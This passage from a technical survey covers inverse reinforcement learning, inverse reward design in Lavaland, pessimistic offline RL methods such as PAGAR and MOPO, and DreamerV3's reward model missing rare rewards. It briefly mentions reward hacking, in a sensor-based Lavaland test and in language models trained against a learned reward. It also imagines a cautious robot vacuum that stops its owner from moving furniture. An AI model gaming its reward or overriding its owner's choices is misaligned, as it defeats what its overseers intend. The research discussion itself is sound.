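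No experiment can rule out a reward that is zero everywhere, so Amin and Singh require a method to find the right reward only when the agent's true reward is not constant.

Potential shaping is missing from their list because a shaped reward depends on where the agent came from as well as where it arrives.

They remove the experimental ambiguity with two binary searches. The first finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards. The observer groups the candidate states into pairs and builds an environment where the agent can either stay in its current state or switch to the other state in the pair. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the list of candidates.

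The second search measures every other state against these two extremes. Once the agent enters the best or worst state, it can never leave. In each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. In the corridor, an agent in cell 2 takes the gamble if 1 − α is at least x. The observer starts with α = ½. If the agent gambles, x is at most ½, and the next experiment uses α = ¾ to test whether x is at most ¼. Ten experiments narrow x to an interval of length 1/1024. Each state has its own gamble, so the observer can search for all their rewards in parallel.

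The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, 21 experiments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles. But in each experiment the observer has to see the agent's choice in every state, and must be able to send the agent from any state to any other. Amin and Singh call that much control unrealistic.

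### Fixing the scale with a known reward

A year later, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) added a second source of reward. In this setting, a person brings the same private reward θ to every task, and each task adds a reward R that the observer knows. The person maximises θ + R. For a self-driving car, R might reward completing a parallel park, while θ covers courtesy to other drivers. A car that maximised R alone might park successfully but block in the cars next to it.

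Adding a known reward to a task can help measure an unknown one. In the original dry corridor, behaviour alone cannot distinguish "reach 3" from the same reward doubled. If the task also gives a reward of 1.5 for each arrival in cell 2, an agent that privately values cell 3 at 1 stays in cell 2, where it collects 15 instead of 10. An agent that values cell 3 at 2 walks on and collects 20 instead of 15. A smaller known reward of 0.5 distinguishes an agent with no private reward, which stays in cell 2 for a return of 5, from one that values cell 3 at 1, which walks on and collects 10.

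Only an additive constant in the private reward remains hidden. Suppose two private rewards θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, and the task reward is R = −θ′. A person with private reward θ′ then has a total reward of zero and finds every policy equally good. A person with private reward θ has a total reward of θ − θ′, which is higher in some state j than in some state i. If the environment lets a person in state i either stay there or move to j for good, staying is a mistake for the second person but not for the first. The constant remains hidden because adding it to θ raises the return of every policy equally.

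If the learner can choose the tasks, it needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to determine a person's private rewards to within ε, regardless of the number of states. One environment is enough. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state whose reward counts as zero, and the learner varies the task rewards until it finds the values at which the person is indifferent between the two. If the private rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01.

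Amin and colleagues also let an adversary choose the tasks. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than ε. (They rescale returns here, multiplying them by 1 − γ.) The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out the candidates on one side of a cut through the centre, and the learner fits a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. The total number of mistakes is at most

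2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε),

where d is the number of states minus one. For 100 states and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 164,000. Some of that may be slack in the analysis, but Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than some multiple of d log(1/ε) mistakes. Their adversary asks about one state at a time and sets the task reward so that the learner's guess is wrong about half the time, whereas a learner that chooses its own tasks can test all the states in a single demonstration.

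A limit on mistakes does not guarantee that the learner ever finds θ. If the adversary repeats the same task forever, the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes, while the set of candidate rewards stays large. The learner could then fail badly on the first new task.

### Two noisy experts

These methods need a series of experiments because an optimal agent's choices show only which action is better. The choices of a noisy agent, like those Cao and colleagues study, also show how much better it is, so two environments can be enough.

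For two experts with the same reward in different environments, their formula gives two expressions for the reward of each state and action:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

Each state and action gives one such linear equation, and the unknowns are the values v₁ and v₂ in every state. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to a constant if the equations leave no other freedom in the solution, a condition they call value-distinguishing. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show that this condition is also necessary, and that a computer can check it by testing whether the matrix of the system has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

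The dry and slippery corridors fail this test. They give nine equations in six unknowns, but the rank is 4 and the test requires 5. (To keep the reward of each action the same in both corridors, we now reward the agent for being in a cell, not for arriving there.) The corridors differ only in the effect of going right from cell 2, which adds just one constraint. A reward shaped with potential 0 in cells 1 and 3 and any nonzero potential in cell 2 still fits both experts. If the floor of cell 1 is slippery too, so that going right from there fails half the time, the rank rises to 5 and these shaped rewards no longer fit both experts.

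The two experts could instead share one environment and have different discount factors. Shaping cancels out of an agent's return only if the shaping term uses the agent's own discount factor, so a shaped reward that fits an expert with γ = 0.9 will generally not fit one with γ = 0.5. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors are enough when the actions lead to sufficiently different states. The original corridor meets this condition without slippery floors.

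In their experiments, all 100 randomly generated pairs of 18-state environments passed the rank test. A pair of 10-by-10 grids that differed only in how often moves went astray (40 per cent versus 20 per cent) also passed.

The reward recovered from real data can be inaccurate even when the environments pass the test. If the agent slips one time in a thousand on each floor, the rank is still 5, but the two experts behave almost identically, so small errors in their estimated action probabilities produce large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues note that the method is stable only if the system is well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution. Rolland and colleagues add a version of the test for estimated transition probabilities. This version requires a margin that grows with the estimation error.

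### Things the agent cannot influence

Suppose a lamp in the corridor switches itself on and off, and the agent prefers it on. The agent's actions don't affect the lamp, so its behaviour never reveals this preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever the state includes a variable that evolves independently of the actions and of the rest of the state, no number of experts can identify the reward, even up to a constant. Amin and colleagues describe the extreme case, an environment where all actions have the same effect, so an observer learns nothing about the agent's reward whatever task rewards the observer chooses.

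Rolland and colleagues tested their result on a grid where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent an extra step. The state records the cell and the wind direction, which makes 400 states. Observing up to four experts, each under a different wind distribution, narrowed the set of possible rewards, but adding more experts did not narrow it further. They suspect that this limit is related to the number of wind directions.

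Rolland and colleagues recovered a reward that misdescribed what the expert valued, yet an agent trained on it in a grid with a new wind distribution still behaved optimally. They show that rewards fitting the observed experts are good enough for a new environment exactly when observing an expert there would not rule any of them out.

The condition also held in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while random shocks change its productivity. Two versions of the model gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but they were enough to predict the firm's decisions in a third version with much larger shocks. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could recover it exactly.

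For a planner, this is often the more useful guarantee, because errors in the reward for a lamp or the weather do no harm if no plan can change either one. An error about the lamp starts to matter if a new environment gives the agent a light switch.

### Choosing the next maze

Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for choosing the most informative environment first when only a limited set is available. For each environment, the experimenter considers every behaviour that a still-feasible reward could produce and calculates how much of the set of feasible rewards the least informative behaviour would eliminate. The experimenter then picks the environment where this guaranteed reduction is largest.

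The reduction has diminishing returns, meaning that an environment rules out at least as many rewards early on as it would later. Amin and Singh use this to prove that the greedy rule, given about n ln(V/ε) experiments, comes within ε of the best guarantee any strategy could achieve with n experiments, where V is the volume of the initial set.

They tested the rule on a simulated agent in a 10-by-10 grid, where the experimenter could add walls but not change how the agent moved. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They measured error as the largest difference between any cell's estimated and true reward. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5 even for the best of many combinations of maze and settings. After 25 mazes it was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy rule needed only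 16 mazes to reach 0.97. Amin and Singh suggest that the random methods levelled off because typical random mazes provided little new information by then.

Walls are informative because they change distances. Suppose the agent walks to a cell y four steps away when the cell with the highest reward, x, is 11 steps away. With γ = 0.9 and no rewards along the way, the reward of y must be at least 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of the reward of x.

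The exact greedy rule requires too much computation, so Amin and Singh approximated it by sampling ten candidate mazes and 1,000 feasible rewards in each round. Even this crude search did much better than choosing mazes at random, although the test used a simulated agent that made no mistakes.

### The cost of more environments

Someone has to build these environments, and an expert has to act well in each of them. Building a maze in a simulator is easy, but building 25 different kitchens or road layouts is not. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert in an environment that changes over time, as financial markets do. This avoids the construction work, but the observer can't choose the changes, and the expert has to adapt to each one while keeping the same reward.

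Good behavior is harder to demonstrate as the environment becomes less familiar. Suppose a person in the slippery corridor values cell 2 at x = 0.8. When the floor slips half the time, they should go right, since 0.8 is below the threshold of 0.91. But if they wrongly believe that it slips three times in four, they act on a threshold of 0.77 and stay. An observer who assumes the person knows the true odds concludes that x is at least 0.91 and rules out the true reward. A plain binary search never recovers from this error, because all its later experiments test values in the wrong half.

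Real people also demonstrate single trajectories rather than complete policies. Amin and colleagues note that a person who starts the task from the beginning may never reach the state where the learner went wrong. In their version for trajectories, the person therefore takes over from that state, and the learner waits for a batch of demonstrations before it updates. The bound on mistakes then grows roughly as 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

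Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, use a single training environment instead of building new ones, and choose what to ask the designer about it. Their method extends inverse reward design, which treats the designer's written reward as evidence about what the designer really wants. The program offers the designer a small set of candidate rewards, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment.

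Their example is a shopping assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. She dislikes stopovers and overnight flights, and she adjusts the assistant's reward until it picks the right flight from a training list, a nonstop one for $7. She doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly chose one. The program then offers her two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One leads to a $6 flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice of the $8 flight reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. Restricting the options makes her compare second-best outcomes, much as a wall in a maze makes an agent choose between second-best cells.

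The program selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if her true reward were known. The subtraction keeps the program from asking questions that Alice would answer almost at random. Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flights and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid, and measured regret in new environments. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions outperformed a single choice from the full list of rewards. Selecting the questions by information gain improved the results substantially. The designer in these tests was simulated and answered according to the same formula the program used to interpret the answers, so the results do not show how well the method works with real people.

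The method can only compare behaviours that are possible in the training environment. If the training list contained no overnight flights, every candidate reward would lead to a daytime flight, so Alice's answers could not reveal how she feels about flying at night.

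## Lavaland: planning when the data say nothing about a hazard

A training list without overnight flights could not show how Alice felt about flying at night. A robot may face the same kind of gap when it is already at work and has nobody to ask. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studied this case in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets. Later the robot enters a map where the shortest path crosses lava, which the written reward does not penalise.

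### What a written reward reveals

Inverse reward design treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the true reward. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce behaviour they consider good in the maps they have in mind. In Lavaland, a reward is a list of weights, one per terrain feature, and a route's return is the sum of the weights of its cells.

The robot first works out how it would behave in the training map under the written reward, and counts the cells of each type along the way. Call this list of counts φ. For every candidate list of true weights w, it then calculates how likely a designer with those weights would be to write this reward:

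P(written reward | w) = exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w·φ is the true return of the training behaviour, β measures how reliably the designer picks good rewards, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Multiplying by the prior probability of w and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives a probability distribution over true rewards.

Suppose the training map has a short route over two dirt cells and two grass cells, and a long route over six dirt cells. Dirt has a weight of −1, and the robot takes the long route under the written reward. If the true weight of grass were −1, the short route would be better by 2. With β = 1 and one possible written reward for each route, the designer would then choose the reward for the long route 12 per cent of the time. If the true weight were −4, the long route would be better by 4, and the designer would choose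 its reward 98 per cent of the time. A robot that starts with equal odds on the two weights therefore ends up 89 per cent confident that the weight is −4.

Neither route contains lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula, including in Z(w). The written reward is therefore equally likely under every lava weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the inference leaves the robot's beliefs about lava unchanged.

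Calculating Z(w) takes a lot of computation because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One sums over a random sample of rewards. The other treats the written reward as β demonstrations of the training behaviour and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. The second works because a written reward, read this way, conveys little more than which behaviour is good in the training map, so it leaves the same kind of ambiguity as a demonstration.

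### Three weights for lava

In the new map, the robot can reach the target by crossing two dirt cells and one lava cell, or by taking a detour over six dirt cells. The target is worth 10. The robot assigns equal probability to three lava weights.

| Lava weight | Return through the lava | Return of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 13 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| −8 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 4 |
| Worst case | 0 | 4 |

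A robot that takes the written reward literally uses a lava weight of 0 and drives through the lava. A robot that maximises the expected return also drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the expected return is the same as planning with the mean weights, here −1 for lava, so the robot's uncertainty has no effect on its route. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

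Both methods depend heavily on the prior, since nothing else determines the lava weight. Worst-case planning uses a finite sample of candidate rewards, so its caution about lava depends on the lowest lava weight in that sample. If that weight were −3, the worst case for the short route would be 5, and the cautious robot would drive through the lava too.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If 10 is added to the return of every route under the third candidate, the detour still beats the lava route by 4 under that candidate, but the returns become 10 for the lava route and 14 for the detour. The worst case across all candidates is then 8 for the lava route and 4 for the detour, so the robot drives through the lava because of a constant that has no bearing on which route is better. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure each candidate's returns relative to a reference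 point. They compared three: the starting state, the average features seen in training, and the other routes available in the map. With the starting state as reference, the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates differ strongly. The training average worked best in their preliminary tests, probably because the test maps usually had a route much like those in training.

The robot can also take the worst case separately for each cell. Suppose one candidate gives lava −8 and mud +5, and another gives lava +5 and mud −8. A route with one cell of each scores −3 under either candidate, so its whole-route worst case is −3. Taking the lower weight for each cell gives −16. Neither candidate gives both terrains −8, but the per-cell method was substantially more robust in the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because it needs only one pessimistic candidate in the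 sample for each terrain, whereas the whole-route method needs a single candidate that is pessimistic about all of them.

### The Lavaland experiment

The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and in the test maps lava replaced 5 per cent of the terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared how often the route touched lava for a robot that took the written reward literally and for robots that used each approximation of the inference.

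In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava that the training map never activated. A second version modelled reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. Two sensors identified the terrain and always gave the same readings in training, but the first classified lava as grass and the second classified it as a target. A robot that took its reward literally might head for the lava if that reward relied on the second sensor. The cautious robot inferred that a reward based on either sensor would explain the training behaviour, so it went to a target that both sensors classified as a target. It reliably avoided the lava in these simple versions.

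The two harder versions gave the robot no lava feature. Instead, it observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward model to 1,000 labelled samples of dirt, grass and targets, with rewards of 0.1, −0.2 and 1. This model, which resembles the ones that planners learn, gave arbitrary outputs for lava. The inference still helped, because many other linear rewards would have produced the same training behaviour while assigning lava a low reward. In the other version, a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used those labels. All the methods did worse there, partly because the classifier often mistook at least one lava cell for a target.

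The designer was simulated, and the true reward was always linear in the features. If the robot had seen terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would have described the task well, and planning cautiously would not have fixed that. The method also has to solve planning problems during inference, which limits it to small environments.

### Training a policy against a set of rewards

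Caution can also start from demonstrations. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward), which keeps every reward under which the demonstrator does well enough, with a margin δ that sets how well. It then trains a policy, the protagonist, against an adversary that picks the reward from this set under which the protagonist has the most regret. A second policy, the antagonist, estimates the best achievable return under that reward. The aim is

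minimise over policies π: the maximum over rewards r in the set of [best return under r − return of π under r]

In the three-cell corridor, the set would contain both "reach 3" and "avoid 1". If the protagonist stopped in cell 2, as "avoid 1" allows, the adversary would choose "reach 3", giving a regret of 10. Always going right has no regret under either reward, so training should favour it.

Training this way protects the agent's behaviour without shrinking the set of possible rewards. Both rewards fit the demonstrations as well as they did before, so the agent still hasn't learned which one is true. Similarly, the robot in Lavaland takes a detour without finding out whether lava is harmful. To narrow the set, it would need new evidence, such as the designer's answers to the questions that Mindermann and colleagues used. In a new environment, a policy trained against the old set may have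 high regret under one of the rewards in that set, so the training has to start again.

Regret needs no separate reference point, because adding a constant to every return does not change it. But it counts missed opportunities as losses, so minimising it can lead to bolder behaviour. For the three lava weights above, the largest regret is 4 for driving through (if the weight is −8) and 9 for the detour (if it is +5), so a robot that must pick one route would drive through. If it can randomise, driving through 69 per cent of the time lowers its largest expected regret to about 2.8, the minimum possible. With a weight of −20 in place of −8, the detour becomes the better fixed route.

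Zhou and Li prove that the resulting policy is acceptable for the task if the set contains rewards that rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, these rewards separate the two groups clearly enough, and some policy does reasonably well under the whole set. Nobody can check these conditions directly without knowing the task's true reward, so Zhou and Li treat δ as a setting to adjust. The set may exclude every suitable reward if it is too small, but no policy can do well under all the rewards if the set includes every possible one.

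In practice, PAGAR updates the antagonist, the protagonist and the reward in turn, with a penalty that pushes the reward back into the set when it leaves. In small mazes where the agent sees only its surroundings, PAGAR needed fewer steps to learn from ten demonstrations, or from one, than the imitation methods it built on. Zhou and Li also used ten demonstrations from one maze to train policies in three mazes with different layouts, and PAGAR again did better than the alternatives. On four simulated bodies with fixed datasets, adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the score from 81 to 93 for the cheetah and by smaller amounts for the hopper and the ant, but made no difference for the walker.

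### Penalising uncertainty in a learned model

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset, as Dreamer 4 does, so new experience cannot correct its models. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, make such an agent cautious by subtracting a penalty from the reward at each imagined step:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

In the theory behind the penalty, u(s,a) is an upper bound on the world model's error in predicting the next state. An error changes the predicted return because the predicted state may have a different value from the true one. If rewards never exceed r_max in size, state values never exceed r_max/(1 − γ) in size, so an error of size u at one step changes the predicted return by at most γu·r_max/(1 − γ). Setting λ = γr_max/(1 − γ) therefore makes the penalised return a lower bound on the true return. At γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99.

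Yu and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest penalised return has a true return of at least

J(π) − 2λ × (the discounted sum of u along π's imagined rollouts)

for any policy π one cares to compare. The policy that collected the data should have a small sum, because the model learned from the states it visited. The trained agent should therefore do about as well as that policy or better, and it can still leave familiar states when the gain outweighs the penalty.

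This analysis assumes a known reward function. With a perfect world model, u would be zero everywhere, so a learned reward model could assign lava any value without incurring a penalty. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as part of the next state, so that u bounds the error in both the state and reward predictions.

The true error is unknown, so the practical version of MOPO estimates it with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. Each network predicts the next state and reward along with a standard deviation, and the penalty is the largest standard deviation in the group. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they set λ by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual penalty in MOPO-style methods as disagreement, or how much the networks' predictions differ. MOReL, from the same year, instead ends the imagined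 rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold. MOPO's softer penalty lets the agent cross a few uncertain states and return to familiar ones.

The penalty often helped. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah running, relabelled them with a reward for jumping, and trained on them. MOPO reached a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for the same method without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. When a simulated ant had to learn to run at an angle from recordings of running straight ahead, the return was 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without. But on a dataset that mixed expert and mediocre hopping, MOPO scored 24, the version without the penalty scored 56, and copying the data scored 112.

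### When an ensemble agrees and is wrong

Suppose five reward networks learn from labelled dirt, grass and targets, and all five give lava the same reward as dirt. Because they agree, a penalty based on disagreement does not deter the robot from crossing lava. Networks with the same design and data can extrapolate in the same wrong way. An ensemble includes only the few reward functions that training produced, whereas the distribution in inverse reward design includes every lava weight that the prior allows.

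Sharing parts of a network makes this more likely. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested an ensemble that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot and penalises reward by disagreement. Its five members share most of one network, so they can disagree only about information that the shared part retains. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but greatly understated their size. At 100 steps, the true value lay within one standard deviation of the prediction 4.6 per cent of the time, when it should have done so about 68 per cent of the time. This was partly because the software fed the members' average prediction back to all of them at every step. When each member continued from its own prediction, the figure rose to 33 per cent. A larger λ can correct a constant underestimate, but this one grew with rollout length. Singh used one robot,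 one gait and one dataset, and trained no policy, so the effect on a planner is unknown.

Disagreement that ranks errors well in familiar states may also fail to do so in unfamiliar ones. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement in a DreamerV3 study ranked errors well only near the training data. By contrast, *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked an ensemble's disagreement during training on a hopping task with varying friction, and found that it clearly separated unfamiliar tasks from familiar ones. Disagreement on unfamiliar tasks never fell below 11.5 times its final level on familiar ones, and ended at about 28 times that level. But these figures are averages, and a planner that searches for high reward and low penalty may find unfamiliar cases where disagreement is low.

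The size of the penalty is also hard to carry over from one task to another, because the scale of disagreement depends on the task. *UNIQ* (2026) notes this problem and proposes a way to normalise the scale.

### The price of caution

Worst-case planning penalises good surprises along with bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. If lava in the earlier example were really worth +5, the cautious robot would forgo 9 in reward on every trip. Even if the three weights were equally likely, it would earn 3 less on average than a robot that planned for the mean weight. This loss is worth accepting if the bad outcome is irreversible or if nobody trusts the probabilities.

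A more basic objection is that the agent now maximises something other than the intended reward. A robot vacuum cleaner penalised for entering unfamiliar rooms could avoid the penalty by cleaning only rooms it knows, but also by stopping its owner from moving the furniture. A capable agent might put a lot of effort into keeping the world familiar.

Some newer methods reduce the drawbacks of pessimism by being less pessimistic. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) plans for the average over an ensemble of world models. Averaging makes more sense there than for lava because the agent sees the results of its actions and can adapt to the model that fits them. The Lavaland robot gets no such feedback about its reward. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies ranging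 from optimistic to pessimistic and chooses between them in each state once the agent can act in the real environment.

Defenders of pessimism reply that an overly cautious robot fails safely. If every action could lead to a disaster according to its model, the robot stops moving, and its designers can then add data showing that some actions are safe. The designers could also make the robot pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether a cell would damage it, and have it plan for the average case otherwise.

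*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives this reply some theoretical support. In the paper's model, a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment is useless but harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. Catastrophe in the model comes from an agent that is very good at maximising a wrong reward. The result therefore applies better to a robot that stands still than to one that guards the furniture, which is competently pursuing a wrong objective. Standing still can also do harm, for instance when a car stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

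Caution may also decrease if training continues. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies language models trained to reason, first on fixed data with a penalty for straying from a reference model, then online against a learned reward. It reports that a stronger penalty in the first phase led to more reward hacking in the second.

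## Dreamer: a reward model that misses rare rewards

No training map in Lavaland contained lava, so the robot could not have learned the reward for lava. A reward model can also miss rewards that are in its training data. In 2023, researchers found that DreamerV3's reward model predicted no reward where some of the largest rewards in its training data occurred.

### Real states in training, imagined states in use

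Dreamer stores the images, actions and rewards of its past episodes in a replay buffer. During training it draws short sequences from the buffer, and the encoder turns their images into internal states, called latent states. The reward model predicts a reward from each latent state, and training reduces the difference between this prediction and the recorded reward. The same model predicts the reward for every state in the imagined rollouts that train the policy. These predictions also train the critic, the network that estimates the return beyond the end of a rollout.

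DreamerV3 trains its world model and reward model on a single objective, which combines the errors in reconstructing the image, predicting the reward, predicting whether the episode continues and predicting the next latent state. Hafner and colleagues tested which errors matter most by stopping either the image errors or the reward and value errors from shaping the latent states. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mainly on the image errors. An event that brings a reward but changes few pixels, such as a block touching the side of a bin, may therefore barely change the latent state.

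The reward model's inputs also differ between training and use. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) introduced the second version of Dreamer, whose reward model trains on latent states computed partly from the current image. Imagined rollouts have no images, so the world model predicts the part of the state that an image would have supplied. Training brings these predictions closer to the states computed from real images, but a rollout can still reach states that no real image would produce, and the buffer holds no reward labels for those states.

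In the 2023 version of DreamerV3, the policy and the critic learned only from predicted rewards. If the reward model predicted zero for an event, the policy got no credit for causing it, even if the buffer held a hundred examples of the real reward.

### Why predicting zero costs little

Suppose an episode lasts 300 steps and the agent receives a single reward of 1, when a block first touches a bin. The camera doesn't show exactly when that happens. The table gives the total squared error over the episode for four possible predictions.

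| Prediction | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 at the right step | 0 |
| 1, but one step late | 2 |
| 0 at every step | 1 |
| 0.2 at each of five steps, including the right one | 0.8 |

A reward predicted one step late counts as two errors, because the model misses the real reward and then predicts one that isn't there. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) suggests that this is why reward models fail to predict rare rewards at all.

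The last row complicates their explanation. If contact is equally likely at any of five steps, predicting 0.2 at each step minimises the squared error, so a perfectly trained model would spread the reward out instead of dropping it. But spreading it out lowers the squared error by only 0.2 per episode, and a network that is still learning may gain more from improving its other predictions. If training minimises the absolute error instead, zero is the best prediction, with an error of 1 against 1.6 for the spread-out reward.

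### The evidence that reward prediction was the bottleneck

Lee and colleagues studied four tasks with rare rewards:

- RoboDesk, where a simulated arm pushes one block into a bin, pushes another off the table and presses a button, in that order;
- Hand, where a robot hand turns a block to a series of target orientations;
- Earthmoving, where a wheel loader picks up rocks and dumps them in a truck;
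- Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that gives a reward of 1 for the first time the player reaches each of 22 achievements.

In RoboDesk and Hand, each completed subtask earns 300, on top of small rewards for making progress.

DreamerV3's reward model missed many of the rare rewards in all four tasks, and the agents' failures corresponded to the rewards it missed. In RoboDesk, the model did not reliably predict the reward for completing the second subtask, and the agent got stuck after the first. In Earthmoving, the model missed the reward for a successful dump, and the loader often dropped its rocks outside the truck.

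These matches do not show which problem came first, since an agent that rarely completes the second subtask also gives its reward model few examples of it. Better evidence comes from changing only the rewards. Lee and colleagues' method, DreamSmooth, spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before the episode enters the replay buffer. If a reward of 1 becomes 0.2 at each of five steps, a prediction that is one step late is wrong by 0.2 at two steps, for a total squared error of 0.08. Predicting zero throughout gives a larger error of 0.2. Without smoothing, the late prediction would have twice the error of predicting zero.

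Their uniform smoothing used nine steps, so predicting a reward up to four steps off still gives a lower error than predicting zero. They also tried Gaussian smoothing, which turns a reward of 300 into a bell curve that peaks at about 40, and an exponential moving average, which spreads a reward only over later steps.

In three training runs per method, Gaussian and uniform smoothing made DreamerV3 learn faster and perform better on RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving. The moving average also helped, but generally less. Smoothing made little difference on seven standard control tasks and six Atari games, where the rewards were already easy to predict. Smoothing also helped TD-MPC, which learns its value estimates from real rewards and uses a reward model only when it plans. Without smoothing, TD-MPC could not consistently reach even the first target in Hand.

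Lee and colleagues checked several other explanations on RoboDesk. Enlarging the reward model from four layers of 768 units to six layers of 1,280 had almost no effect, so the network was probably not too small. Drawing half the training sequences from those with a rare reward helped, but the agent still learned more slowly than with smoothing. This method also requires someone to decide beforehand which rewards are important. Replacing DreamerV3's loss function with squared error did not solve the problem, and absolute error made performance much worse, as the example above suggests it would.

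### Does smoothing change the task?

Smoothing changes the agent's reward function, so it could also change which behaviour is best. Lee and colleagues prove that the moving average doesn't, provided that the state includes the agent's history and delayed rewards are scaled up enough to offset discounting. This kind of smoothing is a form of potential shaping, with a potential equal to the negative of the reward that the agent has earned but not yet received.

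The proof does not cover Gaussian or uniform smoothing, which give part of the reward before the event. Whether the event happens depends on what the agent does next, so the early reward isn't a fixed function of the past. The total reward for a completed episode stays the same (apart from small effects near its start and end), but the reward model has to predict part of it before the event.

In Crafter, smoothing helped the reward model detect rewards more reliably for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents ever reached, yet agents with Gaussian or uniform smoothing performed worse than the unmodified DreamerV3. Lee and colleagues suspected that the model often predicted rewards that never came, because Crafter has many sources of reward. They also compared three versions of uniform smoothing. Spreading each reward over the next four steps worked best, followed by spreading it in both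 directions and then over the previous four steps.

The accuracy measure also makes smoothing look better than it was. It counted a reward as registered if the prediction at that step exceeded half the target, and smoothing lowers the target. Under Gaussian smoothing, a prediction of about 0.07 would be enough for a reward of 1, compared with 0.5 without smoothing. The measure did not count false positives.

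### What later versions changed

These results describe the 2023 version of DreamerV3. In a later revision, Hafner and colleagues also trained the critic on recorded rewards from the replay buffer, with 0.3 times the weight given to imagined rollouts, to help in environments where rewards are hard to predict. A reward that the reward model misses can therefore still reach the critic, and through it the policy. The researchers also initialised the reward model's output weights to zero, because randomly initialised networks could predict large rewards and delay learning.

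Dreamer 4 changed the reward model itself. At each step, the model predicts the current reward and the rewards of the next eight steps, so it has to detect upcoming rewards. Half its training sequences come from stretches in which a player completes one of the tasks, which is similar to the oversampling that Lee and colleagues tried. Oversampling could make rewards look more common than they are. To avoid this in the world model, Hafner and colleagues train its predictions of future states only on the sequences drawn evenly from the whole dataset.

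DreamerV3 is still a common reference point, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats it as representative of agents that learn in imagination.

### How much return a reward error can cost

The bound by Timor and colleagues adds a term for world-model error to the reward term ε/(1 − γ). In full, the gap between a policy's true return and the return that the learned models predict is at most

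ε_rew/(1 − γ) + [γL_r(1 + L_π) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)))] × ε_dyn

Here ε_rew is the largest reward error, written ε earlier, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how fast the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change with their inputs.

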